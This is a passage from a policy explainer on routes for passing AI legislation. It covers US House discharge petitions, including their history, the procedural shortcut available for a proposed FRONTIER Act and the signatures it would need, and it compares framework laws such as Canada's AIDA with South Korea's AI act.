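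Discharge petitions seldom produce laws. Members have filed 676 since 1935, of which 44 reached the required 218 signatures and seven led to laws, according to Axios' *Congress rebuilds this rare "Hail Mary" tactic into a major new weapon* (2025). The present Congress has used them far more successfully. By June 2026, eight petitions had reached the threshold and six of the measures had passed the House, according to the Washington Examiner's *How the once-rare 'discharge petition' is frustrating House GOP leadership* (2026). As of late May, though, only the Epstein files act had become law and several other measures were stuck in the Senate, according to Axios' *Hill Leaders* (2026). Thomas Massie, the Kentucky Republican who led the Epstein petition, told NOTUS that the increase was mostly due to the House's thin majority.

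An ordinary petition for the FRONTIER Act would have come too late for a vote before the election because of the 30-day wait. Members can move faster by writing their own terms of debate for an older bill and using those terms to replace its text, which lets them petition for a vote after seven legislative days. Massie's petition formally concerned H.R. 185, a bill "to advance responsible policies" that another member had already used for a petition, according to records from the Clerk of the House. The older bill has to be broad because a petition can't waive the rule that amendments must stay on the subject. None of the first ten petitions of this Congress names an AI bill, although titles as vague as that of H.R. 185 reveal very little.

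Obernolte and Trahan could perhaps have used this method to get a vote after the election, but they would also have needed 218 signatures. A petition on union contracts reached that number in May, with 211 Democrats and seven Republicans. Only three Republicans signed the September letter on AI, and near-unanimous Democratic support was unlikely. The 11 bills that had cleared committee were better candidates because they faced no 30-day wait and committees had already examined them.

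A petition can also force a vote on a bill that no committee has amended. Johnson has called the tactic "too common", and Scalise wants a higher threshold for many such motions. Democrats will write the House's rules in January, and they may find petitions less attractive once Republicans can use them against a Democratic Speaker.

### Short framework laws

Legislators could also pass a short law that sets out basic duties and leaves the details to regulations. The government could then update the rules without a new bill, and regulations don't lapse when a session ends.

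AIDA was a bill of this kind, and its brevity did not help it pass. Geist objected that it left "virtually all of the heavy lifting" to later regulations. A longer bill that listed the uses it covered might have moved faster.

South Korea's act is a more promising model because the act itself names the main fields it covers. Champagne's list of high-impact uses, which the cabinet could have changed, would have brought AIDA closer to that model.

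That flexibility would have let ministers weaken the act as well as update it. A later cabinet could have removed hiring software from the list, for example, without a vote in Parliament. Parliament could have kept more control by requiring its own approval for any removal. It could also have set a date for reviewing the whole act, as members did with the cybersecurity law.
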